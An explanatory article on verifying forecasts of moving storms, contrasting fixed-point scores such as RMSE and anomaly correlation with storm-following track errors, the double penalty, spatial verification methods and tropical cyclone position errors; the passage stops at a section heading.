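# Scoring forecasts of moving storms: fixed-point verification, storm-following verification and the tracking of tropical cyclones

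## What does it mean to score a forecast at fixed places, and to follow the storm instead?

Forecast verification is the comparison of weather forecasts with the weather that followed. Meteorologists can verify the forecast of a moving storm in two ways. *Eulerian verification* compares forecast and observed values at fixed places and times, such as the wind forecast for a harbour at noon and the wind that blew there at noon. *Lagrangian verification* identifies the storm in the forecast, follows it over time, and compares its path and properties with those of the real storm. The two methods can give different results for the same forecast. A forecast may get a storm's path and strength right but have it reach the harbour hours late. It may also correctly predict a calm day in the harbour while placing a distant storm hundreds of kilometres from its true position.

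### Forecast runs, lead times and analyses

A weather model stores values such as pressure, temperature and wind at points on a grid that covers the globe at many heights. The spacing between points limits the detail. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs its main single forecast at a resolution of 9 km, so a small town and the sea beside it may share a grid point. ECMWF operates both a physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System, and a machine-learning model, AIFS. Both produce values on a grid, so the same verification methods apply to either.

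Every forecast needs a starting state, but observations alone cannot supply one because they leave large gaps, especially over the oceans. Forecasting centres fill the gaps with a short forecast made a few hours earlier. ECMWF's *Data assimilation* page explains that the centre compares this forecast with newly arrived observations and adjusts the model state to reflect them. The result is the *analysis*, a gridded estimate of the actual state of the atmosphere. The Met Office's *Glossary of data terms* describes the same procedure as a way to reach the "best estimate of current atmospheric conditions". Verifiers often treat the analysis as the truth when they score a forecast, even though it is an estimate and partly a product of the model.

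A *forecast run* is one forecast started from one initial time. A new run usually starts every 6 or 12 hours; ECMWF starts its ensemble forecasts at 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC, according to ECMWF Code for Earth's *List of Identification Keywords*. The *lead time* is the time between the start of the run and the moment being forecast, and the *valid time* is that moment itself. In ECMWF's data definitions the valid time is simply the start time plus the forecast step:

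$$t_{\text{valid}} = t_{\text{start}} + \text{lead time}$$

If a run starts at noon on Monday, its 36-hour forecast is valid at midnight on Tuesday night. The run that starts six hours later forecasts the same midnight at a lead time of 30 hours, and the next one at 24. Each moment therefore has several forecasts, one from each run. Because forecasts generally get worse as lead time grows, verifiers sort the forecast errors by lead time before averaging them.

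Small errors in the analysis also grow during the run, because the atmosphere is chaotic. To represent this uncertainty, forecasting centres run an *ensemble*, a set of slightly different forecasts for the same period. ECMWF's ensemble has 51 *members*. One starts from the best available initial state, and the other 50 have small changes to the initial state and the model. Each member has its own version of a storm, with its own path. If 17 of the 51 members bring damaging winds to a town, the simplest estimate of the chance of damaging winds there is one in three.

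### What a tropical cyclone's position and intensity are

A tropical cyclone is a rotating storm with a warm core that forms over tropical or subtropical water. The US National Hurricane Center, in its *Glossary of NHC Terms*, also requires organised deep convection (in effect, persistent thunderstorms) and a closed circulation of surface winds around a well-defined centre. A tropical cyclone gets its energy from ocean heat, while extratropical cyclones, the travelling lows of the middle latitudes, get theirs from horizontal temperature contrasts in the air. Meteorologists classify tropical cyclones by sustained wind speed. A tropical storm has winds of 34 to 63 knots (63 to 118 km/h), and a hurricane or typhoon has winds of 64 knots or more.

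A storm's *position* is the location of its centre, usually the point of lowest pressure or lightest wind. The centre can shift with height, so forecasters give its location at the surface. A storm's *intensity* is its maximum sustained surface wind or its minimum central pressure. The National Hurricane Center defines the maximum sustained wind as the highest one-minute average anywhere in the storm, ten metres above the ground with unobstructed exposure. This value describes the storm as a whole, so a town near a 100-knot hurricane may correctly record 40 knots.

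After a storm ends, the warning centre reviews all the available data and compiles a *best track*, the record of the storm's position and intensity. The National Hurricane Center's best track gives values every six hours and at landfall. It is deliberately smooth, leaving out small wobbles between individual position reports, and it may differ from what the centre announced during the storm. After each season, the centre scores its official forecasts against this record, as *NHC Tropical Cyclone Forecast Verification* describes.

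### The gauge on the bridge and the drifting float

The terms Eulerian and Lagrangian come from fluid mechanics. To measure a river, you can fix a gauge to a bridge and record the water that passes (the Eulerian method), or release a float and record what happens to it along the way (the Lagrangian method). Price's *Lagrangian and Eulerian representations of fluid flow* shows both methods in the western North Atlantic, where drifting floats and a moored current meter sampled the same currents at a depth of 1,300 metres. When a float passes the meter, the two should register the same velocity, but at other times their readings may have little in common.

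For any property $c$ of the water, such as its temperature, one equation connects the two kinds of record:

$$\frac{Dc}{Dt} = \frac{\partial c}{\partial t} + \mathbf{V}\cdot\nabla c$$

The left side is the rate of change that the float records. The first term on the right is the rate of change at the bridge. The second multiplies the flow's velocity, $\mathbf{V}$, by how $c$ varies from place to place, to account for different water arriving. If a warm patch drifts under the bridge without cooling, the float inside it records no change, while the gauge records a rise and then a fall. Price gives a computed example in which a flow carries a patch of 49 marked parcels across a fixed box. The number of parcels in the box rises from zero and falls back to zero as the patch passes through, although the patch itself always contains 49.

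The names "Eulerian" and "Lagrangian" are historically misleading. A teaching page from NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, traces them to Leonhard Euler and Joseph-Louis Lagrange, but Price notes that Horace Lamb's standard textbook *Hydrodynamics* credits Euler with both methods. The mathematician Bernhard Riemann did too, according to *A contemporary look at Hermann Hankel's 1861 pioneering work* (Frisch, Grimberg and Villone, 2017). In 1788, Lagrange himself advised readers to prefer what are now called the Eulerian equations because they were simpler. The labels were established by 1860, when the University of Göttingen announced a prize for a theory of fluid motion and distinguished an Eulerian way from a Lagrangian one in the announcement.

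### How forecasters took over the words

In the usual fixed-place method, a verifier takes each grid point, compares the forecast value $x_i$ with the observed or analysed value $y_i$, and averages the result. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) describes current practice: the average runs over all grid points and all start times, and each point counts in proportion to the area it represents. With squared differences and area weights $w_i$, this gives the root-mean-square error:

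$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(x_i - y_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i}}$$

Another common score is the anomaly correlation. The verifier subtracts the normal value for the place and season from both the forecast and the analysis, then calculates how closely the two maps of departures agree in pattern. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. This score and the previous one both represent a storm only as a cluster of grid points with low pressure and high wind, rather than as a single object.

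Froude, Bengtsson and Hodges (2007), in *The Predictability of Extratropical Storm Tracks and the Sensitivity of Their Prediction*, call these two scores "Eulerian-based" and contrast them with storm tracking. They say that the fixed-place scores give information about the prediction of general weather patterns, whereas tracking gives direct information about the prediction of cyclones and may therefore better measure a model's ability to predict the weather. Part of the contrast comes from the choice of variable, because verifiers often apply the traditional scores to the height of the 500-hPa pressure surface, some five and a half kilometres up, where broad waves dominate and individual storms hardly show. Froude and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller-scale field could give very different results. They also object that a well-predicted storm slightly out of place significantly increases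 the root-mean-square error, a problem that remains whatever the variable. Forecasters call this the double penalty. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) explains that, under exact-pixel scoring, a storm 10 km off counts as both a false alarm and a miss.

To follow storms properly, Froude and colleagues had to keep the forecast runs separate. An earlier study by Bengtsson and colleagues had joined the one-day forecasts from successive runs into one series, the two-day forecasts into another, and so on, and looked for storms in each series. Consecutive fields in a series came from forecasts started from different analyses, so a storm could jump between them for no physical reason. This made cyclones hard to follow at longer lead times and probably made the forecasts look worse than they were. Froude's team reran the model from every six-hourly analysis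 out to 14 days, saved the fields every six hours, and followed each storm within a single run. ECMWF, the Met Office and the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction already tracked tropical cyclones this way.

The borrowed term applies more loosely to storms than to floats. A float stays with the same water, but air flows into a tropical cyclone near the surface and out at the top, so a forecaster who follows the storm is following a pattern rather than a body of air. A *tracker* is a program that locates this pattern at each time step by finding storm centres in gridded data, then links the centres into tracks.

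The term "Lagrangian" is also used in different ways. Fehnel (2015), in *Lagrangian Errors*, laid a grid around the moving centre of each North American winter cyclone, put forecast and observed values on it, and averaged the differences at each grid point. *Tracing the Unlabeled Storm* (2026) computes scores only on the cells of a "Lagrangian patch" that travels with a tracked storm. Both methods compare values point by point within a moving frame, whereas Froude and colleagues measure how far the forecast storm's track has strayed from the real one. In *From Nowcasting to Forecasting* (2026), "Lagrangian persistence" is a forecasting method that carries the present cloud field along with its recent motion.

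Climate researchers also use the terms Eulerian and Lagrangian, but for describing how stormy a region is rather than for scoring forecasts. The Eulerian description measures the size of fluctuations around the average flow, and the Lagrangian one counts individual cyclones and anticyclones. *Quantifying the Connection Between Eulerian and Lagrangian Approaches to Studying Storm Tracks* (2021) is about how the two descriptions are related.

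### One storm and one town

At noon on Monday, the centre of a hypothetical hurricane is 720 km out to sea from a coastal town. It heads straight for the town at 20 km/h, and winds of 34 knots or more extend 200 km ahead of the centre. Those winds reach the town after 26 hours, at 14:00 on Tuesday. The centre arrives after 36 hours, at midnight on Tuesday night.

A forecast run starts at that same noon on Monday. It has the storm in the right place, with the right size, strength and heading, but moves it at 18 km/h. In this forecast the 34-knot winds reach the town just before 17:00 on Tuesday and the centre at 04:00 on Wednesday. People will ask different things of it:

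| Question | Asked from | What a verifier would compare |
|---|---|---|
| When will the wind arrive? | the town | the time at which the wind there first reaches a chosen speed |
| Will it hit here? | the town | whether the centre, or winds of a chosen speed, came to the town |
| How strong will it be? | the town or the storm | the peak wind in the town, or the highest wind anywhere in the storm |
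| Does the model move storms too slowly? | the storm | the speed of the forecast and real centres, over many storms |

The arrival of the wind matters more to the town than the arrival of the centre. The National Hurricane Center issues a hurricane warning 36 hours before it expects tropical-storm-force winds, and a hurricane watch 48 hours before, because preparation becomes difficult once those winds set in. The forecast is almost three hours late for the arrival of these winds and four hours late for the arrival of the centre.

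Whether a storm hits a place depends on the definition of a hit, and the National Hurricane Center has several. Landfall means the storm's centre crosses the coastline. A direct hit depends on the radius of maximum wind, which is the distance from the centre to the strongest winds. A place to the left of the track takes a direct hit if the centre passes within that radius, and a place to the right takes one if the centre passes within twice that radius. A strike means the place falls inside a circle 125 nautical miles across, centred slightly to the right of the storm's centre to match the usual spread of hurricane-force winds. A storm can therefore strike a town, and its strongest winds can reach land, while its centre stays at sea. Each definition gives a yes or no for one place, but applying it requires knowing where the storm went.

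A question about strength can refer to the storm itself or to the wind at a fixed place, and people often do not say which. Suppose the forecast gives the hurricane's maximum wind correctly as 90 knots but puts its track 150 km to one side of the town. The intensity forecast is exact, but the forecast of the wind in the town may be badly wrong.

Whether the model moves storms too slowly is hard to judge from the town at all. The late wind in the example came from slow motion, but a forecast storm with the right speed and a smaller wind field, reaching 142 km ahead of the centre instead of 200, would have brought the 34-knot winds at the same late hour. A barometer in the town has the same difficulty. If $\mathbf{C}$ is the velocity of the storm, the pressure $p$ at a fixed point changes at the rate

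$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial t} = \left(\frac{dp}{dt}\right)_{\text{storm}} - \mathbf{C}\cdot\nabla p$$

where the first term on the right is the change seen by an observer who travels with the storm. Near the centre, let the pressure rise outward by 0.2 hPa per kilometre. A storm of constant strength approaching at 20 km/h then makes the barometer fall by 4 hPa an hour. A stationary storm that deepened by 4 hPa an hour over the town would produce the same reading. Only someone who locates the centre at successive times can separate the two, and a single storm would still say little about the model's habits. Froude and colleagues took up the question after seeing forecasts of one Atlantic storm lag behind it, and they needed the signed difference in speed over a large set of tracked storms to answer it.

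## Why can a good forecast in slightly the wrong place get a bad score at fixed points?

Fixed-point scores give no credit for being close, so the double penalty (one for missing the storm where it occurred, another for forecasting it where it did not) applies even when a forecast has the storm's size and strength exactly right. How much the displacement worsens the score depends on the score used, the distance and the size of the storm.

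### The main scores

The root-mean-square error needs area weights because most global grids have equal steps of latitude and longitude. Their cells narrow towards the poles, and a cell at 60° latitude covers half the area of one at the equator. Modellers correct for this with the cosine of the latitude $\phi$. In *VeinCast* (2026), which describes an AI weather model scored on 121 rows of latitude, every point in row $h$ has the weight

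$$w_h = \frac{\cos\phi_h}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h'}\cos\phi_{h'}}$$

where $H$ is the number of rows, so that the weights average 1.

Papers differ in when they take the square root. *WeatherBench 2* (2023), Google and ECMWF's benchmark for AI weather models, takes it after averaging over all forecasts, as the formula in *HEAL-ViT* (2024) shows. *WeatherMesh-3* (2025) takes it for each forecast date and then averages the results. If a model's error is 1 hPa on one date and 7 hPa on another, the *WeatherBench 2* formula gives 5 hPa and the *WeatherMesh-3* formula gives 4 hPa.

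For the anomaly correlation, the normal value that the verifier subtracts is the climatology $c$, a long-term average for each place, day of the year and time of day. With $x'_i = x_i - c_i$ for the forecast and $y'_i = y_i - c_i$ for the analysis, the correlation for one map is

$$\text{ACC} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,x'_i\,y'_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i\,x'^2_i\;\sum_i w_i\,y'^2_i}}$$

Halving every forecast departure leaves this number unchanged, so the anomaly correlation measures pattern and ignores strength.

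Many users care only about a threshold, such as whether the wind will reach gale force. A verifier can then sort every case into one of four classes. A *hit* is an event that the forecast predicted and that occurred, a *miss* is an event that the forecast failed to predict, a *false alarm* is a predicted event that did not occur, and a *correct negative* is a non-event that the forecast got right. *Forecast verification*, a reference site built by meteorologists, has an invented year of daily rain forecasts with 82 hits, 23 misses, 38 false alarms and 222 correct negatives. Three common scores for that year are

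$$\text{probability of detection} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}} = 0.78$$

$$\text{false alarm ratio} = \frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{hits}+\text{false alarms}} = 0.32$$

$$\text{threat score} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}+\text{false alarms}} = 0.57$$

Some hits happen by chance. The equitable threat score subtracts the expected number of these, about 34 here, from both the top and the bottom of the threat score, which lowers the score to 0.44. Verifiers also report the frequency bias, the number of forecast events divided by the number of observed ones. Here it is 1.14, so the forecasts predicted rain slightly too often.

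An ensemble gives many values at each point. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the whole set with the value that occurred. If $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the value will be at most $z$, and $y$ is the observed value, then

$$\text{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}[z\ge y]\big)^2\,dz = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n|x_n-y| \;-\; \frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{n,m}|x_n-x_m|$$

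where $\mathbf{1}[z\ge y]$ is 1 when $z$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise, and the second form is for an ensemble of $N$ members. Its first term is the members' average error, and its second is a credit for how much they differ from one another. Lower is better, and for a single forecast the score is simply the absolute error.

Suppose half the members of an ensemble forecast 40 knots of wind at a harbour, the other half forecast 10, and the wind reaches 40. The average error is 15 knots, and subtracting the credit of 7.5 leaves a score of 7.5 knots. A single forecast of the average, 25 knots, gets a worse score of 15. An ensemble can therefore represent uncertainty about where a storm will go without weakening the storm in any member.

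### A perfect storm in the wrong place

Suppose a round storm lowers the pressure by $A\,e^{-r^2/2s^2}$ at distance $r$ from its centre. Here $A$ is the depth at the centre and $s$ sets the width. The depth falls to 61% of $A$ at distance $s$ and to 14% at $2s$. The forecast storm has the same $A$ and $s$, but its centre is a distance $d$ from the real one.

The squared difference between the two fields has three parts: the square of the forecast storm, the square of the real storm, and minus twice their product. Each square integrates over the map to $\pi s^2A^2$. The product of two equal Gaussians is a narrower Gaussian centred halfway between them, and it integrates to $\pi s^2A^2e^{-d^2/4s^2}$. The total squared error is therefore

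$$E(d) = 2\pi s^2A^2\left(1-e^{-d^2/4s^2}\right)$$

A forecast with no storm at all leaves only the square of the real storm, $\pi s^2A^2$. The two errors are equal when $e^{-d^2/4s^2}=\tfrac12$, which gives

$$d = 2s\sqrt{\ln 2}\approx 1.67\,s$$

For a storm with $s$ = 100 km, the break-even distance is 167 km. A forecast that misplaces the storm by more than this scores worse than a forecast with no storm, even if the storm is otherwise perfect. The hypothetical hurricane that moved 2 km/h too slowly in the forecast would fall that far behind after three and a half days.

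As the distance grows and the storms stop overlapping, the error approaches twice that of the empty forecast, which is the full double penalty. Haiden and Lledó (2023), in *Verifying high-resolution forecasts*, illustrate the same doubling with mean absolute error. They add that most people would still prefer the misplaced forecast, especially if the displacement is small, because anyone issuing a warning would also look at neighbouring points.

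A position error hurts the score for wind more than the score for pressure. Wind blows in opposite directions on the two sides of the centre, so a displaced storm puts wind from the wrong direction over part of the map. If the wind is proportional to the slope of the pressure field described above, the same calculation for the wind vectors gives a break-even distance of only about $1.12\,s$, or 112 km.

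A penalty that is large near the storm becomes tiny when averaged over the globe. Leaving out a storm with $A$ = 50 hPa and $s$ = 100 km adds about 0.15 hPa² to the global mean squared error, which would raise a root-mean-square error of 2 hPa to 2.04 hPa. A model can therefore have a good global score even if its forecasts of tropical cyclones are quite bad. The double penalty matters most in scores for a region or for fields full of small features, such as rain.

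### Why a weaker, smoother storm scores better

Now keep the forecast storm in its wrong position but multiply its depth by $k$. With $\rho = e^{-d^2/4s^2}$, the error becomes

$$E = \pi s^2A^2\left(1+k^2-2k\rho\right)$$

This is smallest at $k=\rho$, where it equals $\pi s^2A^2(1-\rho^2)$. The weakened storm beats the full-strength one at every displacement, and it also beats the empty forecast. For $s$ = 100 km, with the error of the empty forecast set to 1:

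| Displacement | Error at full strength | Depth with the lowest error | Error at that depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 0.44 | 78% of the real storm | 0.39 |
| 167 km | 1.00 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 200 km | 1.26 | 37% | 0.86 |
| 300 km | 1.79 | 11% | 0.99 |

Forecasters don't know the displacement beforehand, so the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average over all the positions the storm might take, which is broader and weaker than the real storm. If the east-west and north-south position errors each have a standard deviation of 100 km, this average is a storm half as deep as the real one, with a width of 141 km instead of 100 km. Its expected error is 0.50, against 0.67 for a full-strength storm at the most likely position. Blurring also raises the expected correlation between the forecast and real storms from 0.67 to 0.71, so using the anomaly correlation only partly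 removes the reward for blurring.

In *Why, when a model resolution is improved, do the forecasts often verify worse?*, Goeber and Wilson of the Met Office derive the rule for any field, so it does not depend on the shape of the storm. If the correlation between forecast and analysis is $R$, and the forecast has no overall bias, the root-mean-square error is lowest when the forecast's variability is $(1-R)\times100\%$ below the real variability. At a correlation of 0.8, a forecaster could lower the error by making the forecast 20% less variable than reality. They call this "hedging" and note that a higher correlation leaves less room for it.

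A physics-based model has no knowledge of its score, but many AI models learn by minimising squared error, and the incentive to blur then acts on the model itself. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, split the squared error by wavelength to show how. Let $P_x$ and $P_y$ be the power in the forecast and the analysis at one wavelength, meaning the variance that features of that size contribute, and let $C$ be the correlation between the two at that wavelength. The wavelength's share of the error is

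$$\left(\sqrt{P_x}-\sqrt{P_y}\right)^2 + 2\sqrt{P_xP_y}\,(1-C)$$

A model that cannot improve $C$ can still shrink the second term by reducing $P_x$. The error is lowest when the ratio of amplitudes, $\sqrt{P_x/P_y}$, equals $C$. Subich and colleagues saw this while training a version of GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model. At a wavelength of about 400 km, the amplitude ratio stayed close to the correlation. The model smoothed features at that scale early in training, then partly sharpened them as it learned to predict them.

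Their remedy replaces $\sqrt{P_xP_y}$ in the second term with the larger of $P_x$ and $P_y$, so shrinking a forecast's storms no longer improves its score. They retrained GraphCast with the new formula and report that its effective resolution improved from 1,250 km to 160 km, but the two figures are defined differently. The first is the wavelength at which the original model's five-day forecasts had lost a quarter of their power, and the second is the wavelength at which the retrained model began to have too much power.

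Five days ahead, the original and retrained models both placed Hurricane Ian of 2022 within about 125 km of its true position, but the original made it unrealistically weak. Over forecasts from June to September 2022, the retrained model removed the extra weakness, while the average distance between forecast and observed centres stayed the same. Blurring had made the intensity forecasts worse without affecting the tracks, which depend on much larger wind patterns.

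### Finer grids and worse scores

Forecasters encountered the double penalty well before AI models, when they made their grids finer. Mass, Ovens and colleagues (2001), in *Does Increasing Horizontal Resolution Produce Better Forecasts?*, examined two years of real-time forecasts for the US Pacific Northwest. Earlier studies, which judged forecasts by eye, had suggested that a grid spacing of 10 km or less generally gave more realistic detail, especially in winds shaped by mountains and by the daily cycle of heating. The full paper, *Does increasing horizontal resolution produce more skillful forecasts?* (2002), became the standard reference for the finding that 4-km forecasts looked more realistic than 12-km ones but gained little on the usual scores.

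*Beyond Correlation and RMSE* (Gilleland, 2024) attributes this paradox to the double penalty and to finer grids having more points at which to be wrong. Goeber and Wilson illustrate the problem with nine grid boxes, one of which has heavy rain. A fine model puts the right amount in a neighbouring box, while a coarse model spreads the same total evenly over four boxes, including the correct one. At a threshold of 1 mm, the fine model has one miss and one false alarm, and an equitable threat score of −0.06. The coarse model has one hit and three false alarms, and scores 0.16.

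The coarse model scores better even though it predicts light rain over four times the observed area and no heavy rain at all. Goeber and Wilson argue that a model developer should probably prefer the fine model, since it might correctly predict the next downpour, while the coarse one may never produce heavy rain. They also point out that if a finer model places the large weather systems more accurately, its small features will also be closer to the right place, which may offset the double penalty.

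### Scoring near misses

Grid-point scores could not show the benefit of finer models, so researchers developed many methods that account for spatial structure. The Spatial Forecast Verification Methods Intercomparison Project compared these methods on the same cases. *The Spatial Verification Method Intercomparison Project*, by Ahijevych, Gilleland and colleagues, summarises the outcome.

The simplest cases had one elliptical patch of rain in the observations and one in the forecast, on a grid of about 4 km. In one case the forecast patch was perfect except that it lay 200 km too far to the right, just touching the real one. In another it was about 800 km away. In a third it was 500 km away and also the wrong shape, four times too wide and a quarter of the correct height. All three forecasts had the same root-mean-square error, 3.5 mm, and the same threat score, zero. A forecast that spread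 rain over eight times the observed area had the best threat score, 0.11, because it was the only one that overlapped the real patch.

Ahijevych and colleagues divide the newer methods into four groups and report which errors each group could diagnose in these cases:

| Group | Displacement | Too large an area | Wrong proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood | indirectly | yes | no |
| Scale separation | no | indirectly | no |
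| Feature-based | yes | yes | possibly |
| Field deformation | yes | yes | yes |

*Neighbourhood methods* relax the demand for an exact match. The best known is the Fractions Skill Score. A verifier chooses a threshold and a window size, then finds the fraction of points above the threshold in the window around each grid point, for the forecast ($f_i$) and for the observations ($o_i$). The score compares the two sets of fractions:

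$$\text{FSS} = 1-\frac{\sum_i(f_i-o_i)^2}{\sum_i f_i^2+\sum_i o_i^2}$$

The score runs from 0 to 1, and Haiden and Lledó suggest 0.5 as a rough lower limit for a useful forecast. A verifier can repeat the calculation with larger windows to find the scale at which the forecast becomes useful. For the patch 200 km out of place, that scale was 200 km. The patch 800 km away had no skill in a window of any reasonable size. The badly proportioned patch became useful at 550 km, but the score doesn't separate the error in its shape from the error in its position.

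Neighbourhood scores reduce the double penalty but do not eliminate it. Antonio (2026), in *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error*, proves that a forecast can usually still improve its score by being too uniform, though often by very little. When the forecast and observed fractions had a correlation of 0.5, the possible gain in the Fractions Skill Score was about 0.01, compared with 0.1 in a newer neighbourhood score. Antonio also shows that the Fractions Skill Score can be higher for forecasts with too many events. Defining an event by a percentile, such as the wettest 5% of points in each field, removes this advantage because the forecast and the observations then have equally many events. However, it also hides any real tendency to forecast too much rain, which then needs a separate check.

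*Scale-separation methods* split the error into contributions from features of different sizes. The intensity-scale method does this with wavelets, which are short wave-like patterns of varying width. When the patch was 200 km out of place, the error was greatest at a scale of 128 km, close to the width of the patch. When it was 800 km out of place, the error was greatest between 512 and 1,024 km. The method responds to displacement, but users cannot tell from the result alone whether the error came from displacement or from something else at the same scale.

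*Feature-based methods* compare objects identified in the forecast and observed fields. The Method for Object-based Diagnostic Evaluation, or MODE, finds connected areas above a threshold, usually after smoothing, and pairs forecast objects with similar observed ones. It then compares properties such as position, area and orientation. In the artificial cases, MODE recovered the displacement and the excess area perfectly, but misclassified the badly proportioned patch as a rotated one. If objects are too far apart, MODE does not pair them and so cannot report a displacement. Gilleland also warns that results can be highly sensitive to the settings. MODE is close to following a storm, but in this form it compares objects at one time and does not link them into tracks.

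*Field-deformation methods* stretch and shift the whole forecast map until it resembles the observed one. In image warping, the observed value at a point $\mathbf{s}$ is the forecast value from some other point $W(\mathbf{s})$, plus an error in intensity:

$$Z(\mathbf{s}) = \hat{Z}\big(W(\mathbf{s})\big)+\varepsilon(\mathbf{s})$$

The function $W$ describes the displacement, and $\varepsilon$ is the error that remains after correcting it. Image warping correctly showed the badly proportioned patch as stretched in one direction and squeezed in the other. However, more than one deformation can give a good fit. In Gilleland's example, there is one forecast circle and two observed ones, neither of which it touches. The warp could move the forecast circle up to one, down to the other, or stretch it over both. Alternatively, the forecast may have included one rain area that didn't occur and missed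 two that did. A user must also decide how much displacement to treat as equivalent to a given error in intensity, and the method provides no natural way to convert between them.

The project's real cases gave less clear results. A panel of scientists rated forecasts of hourly rain over the United States on nine days in 2005. For one model, the equitable threat score at 6 mm was below zero on both 1 June and 4 June, but the panel clearly preferred the 1 June forecast, which had captured the shape of a long band of rain from North Dakota to Texas. The 1 June forecast also did better on the Fractions Skill Score, which showed it to be useful down to 60 km for light rain and the 4 June forecast to be useful at no scale. By one deformation method, the 1 June forecast was better at a threshold of 1 mm, but the 4 June forecast was better at 1.5 mm. The panel's ratings are also an imperfect standard,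 because its members had no common definition of a good forecast and several said afterwards that they had needed more guidance.

### Pooled scores and power spectra

An ensemble can have a good CRPS at every point and still contain no believable storm. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case in which a separate model for each location could give excellent probabilities there, but the forecasts for different locations would be unrelated. Half the members might have a gale at one harbour and half at the next harbour along the coast, with the members that have a gale at each harbour chosen independently.

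A verifier can pool the fields before scoring them. This means replacing the values in a window with their average or maximum, in each member and in the analysis, and calculating the CRPS of the pooled values. Maximum pooling of wind speed does not penalise a forecast for misplacing a storm within the window, but still penalises it for making the storm too weak. Average pooling tests whether the members have the right total over an area, which depends on how neighbouring values vary together. Alet and colleagues used windows from 120 to 3,828 km to compare their ensemble model, FGN, with an earlier Google DeepMind model, GenCast. FGN's CRPS was 6.5% better on average at single points, 8.7% better with average pooling and 7.5% better with maximum pooling, so its advantage at single points did not come with worse spatial structure.

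A power spectrum shows how much variance a field has at each wavelength, so blurring appears as missing power at short wavelengths. WeatherMesh-3's developers measure this with a blur score, $1/\sqrt{S_{500}}$, where $S_{500}$ is the power at a wavelength of 500 km, which they chose somewhat arbitrarily as about the size of a hurricane. Moving every storm the same distance across the map leaves the spectrum unchanged, so a good spectrum means only that the forecast has a realistic amount of detail, not that its storms are in the right place.

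A spectrum can also mislead about realism. FGN's spectra showed no sign of blurring out to 15 days, but its maps of upper-level humidity had faint honeycomb patterns from the model's internal mesh that barely showed up in the humidity spectra. For the height of the 500-hPa surface, the spectrum had a clear kink but the map had no visible flaw. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues use the same combination of single-point CRPS, pooled CRPS and spectra to evaluate WeatherNext Cyclones, and call spectra a "standard, albeit imperfect" measure of physical plausibility. WeatherNext Cyclones adds training on records of real cyclones to the FGN design.

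### What fixed points do well

Fixed-point scores are still useful. They do not require a definition of a storm, so the results do not depend on a choice of threshold, smoothing or pairing rule. They apply equally to hurricanes, heatwaves and ordinary weather, at every height in the atmosphere. They also count every forecast. If a hurricane disappears from a model's forecast on the third day, the model still predicts a wind speed at every grid point on the fourth, and those values go into the average. A comparison of storm positions has to leave out the fourth day because there is no forecast storm to compare with the real one.

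The most important advantage of fixed-point verification is that people live at fixed places. Gilleland gives the example of a misplaced rain area that misses the river catchment one user manages but lies across the flight path another user is planning. The forecast is very bad for the first user and very good for the second, who needed to know that the aircraft must divert. A score that does not penalize displacement would hide the failure at the river.

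For towns threatened by a hurricane, the double penalty may be fair. If the forecast puts the storm on the wrong stretch of coast, one town boards up its windows unnecessarily and another is unprepared. These are two separate losses, so it is correct to count both a false alarm and a miss. Their relative size depends on the user. Goeber and Wilson note that someone who loses heavily from missed events may do best with the coarse model's widespread light rain, while someone who loses heavily from false alarms may prefer the fine model. A developer trying to find out why the second town had no warning needs to know instead how far the forecast storm was from the real one, and in which direction.

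## How are errors in position, timing and intensity measured along a storm's track?

A tracker locates the centre of the forecast storm, and the verifier pairs that storm with a real one. The errors are the distance and direction between the two centres, and the difference in their winds or pressures, at the same valid time. The calculation doesn't compare grid points, so a displaced storm counts as one position error instead of both a miss and a false alarm.

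### Distance and its two parts

The *position error* is the great-circle distance between the forecast and observed centres at the same valid time. The National Hurricane Center calls it the track error and the Met Office the direct positional error. Powell and Aberson (2001), in *Accuracy of United States Tropical Cyclone Landfall Forecasts in the Atlantic Basin*, calculate it in kilometres from the latitudes $\phi$ and longitudes $\lambda$ of the forecast ($f$) and observed ($o$) centres:

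$$d = 111.11\,\arccos\left[\sin\phi_o\sin\phi_f+\cos\phi_o\cos\phi_f\cos(\lambda_o-\lambda_f)\right]$$

The arccosine is in degrees, and one degree of arc on the Earth's surface is 111.11 km long.

A storm that moves too slowly and a storm that drifts off course can have the same position error. To tell them apart, verifiers split the error into a part along the observed direction of motion and a part at right angles to it. Over a few hundred kilometres they can treat the Earth as flat. The forecast centre then lies $\Delta x = 111.11\,(\lambda_f-\lambda_o)\cos\phi_o$ to the east of the real one and $\Delta y = 111.11\,(\phi_f-\phi_o)$ to the north. If the real storm is heading in direction $\theta$, measured clockwise from north, then

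$$\text{AT} = \Delta x\sin\theta+\Delta y\cos\theta, \qquad \text{CT} = \Delta x\cos\theta-\Delta y\sin\theta$$

and $d^2\approx\text{AT}^2+\text{CT}^2$. AT is the *along-track error*, positive when the forecast centre is ahead of the real one. CT is the *cross-track error*, which in this formula is positive to the right.

The Met Office's *Tropical cyclone forecast verification* uses the same signs in the northern hemisphere but makes the cross-track error positive to the left in the southern hemisphere. The side changes because the storms' usual tracks in the two hemispheres are mirror images. In both, tropical cyclones commonly travel west, curve towards the pole and then turn east. A positive cross-track error for a westward-moving storm therefore means that the forecast centre is too close to the pole in either hemisphere.

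Authors do not always use these terms strictly. In *FuXiWeather2*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) report "along-track position errors" for their AI model of 133 km at three days and 283 km at five, compared with 167 km and 348 km for ECMWF's main forecast. They don't define the term and also call these figures track errors, so the figures are probably full position errors. If read as along-track errors, they would imply that the model's storms were several hours early or late.

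### From kilometres to hours

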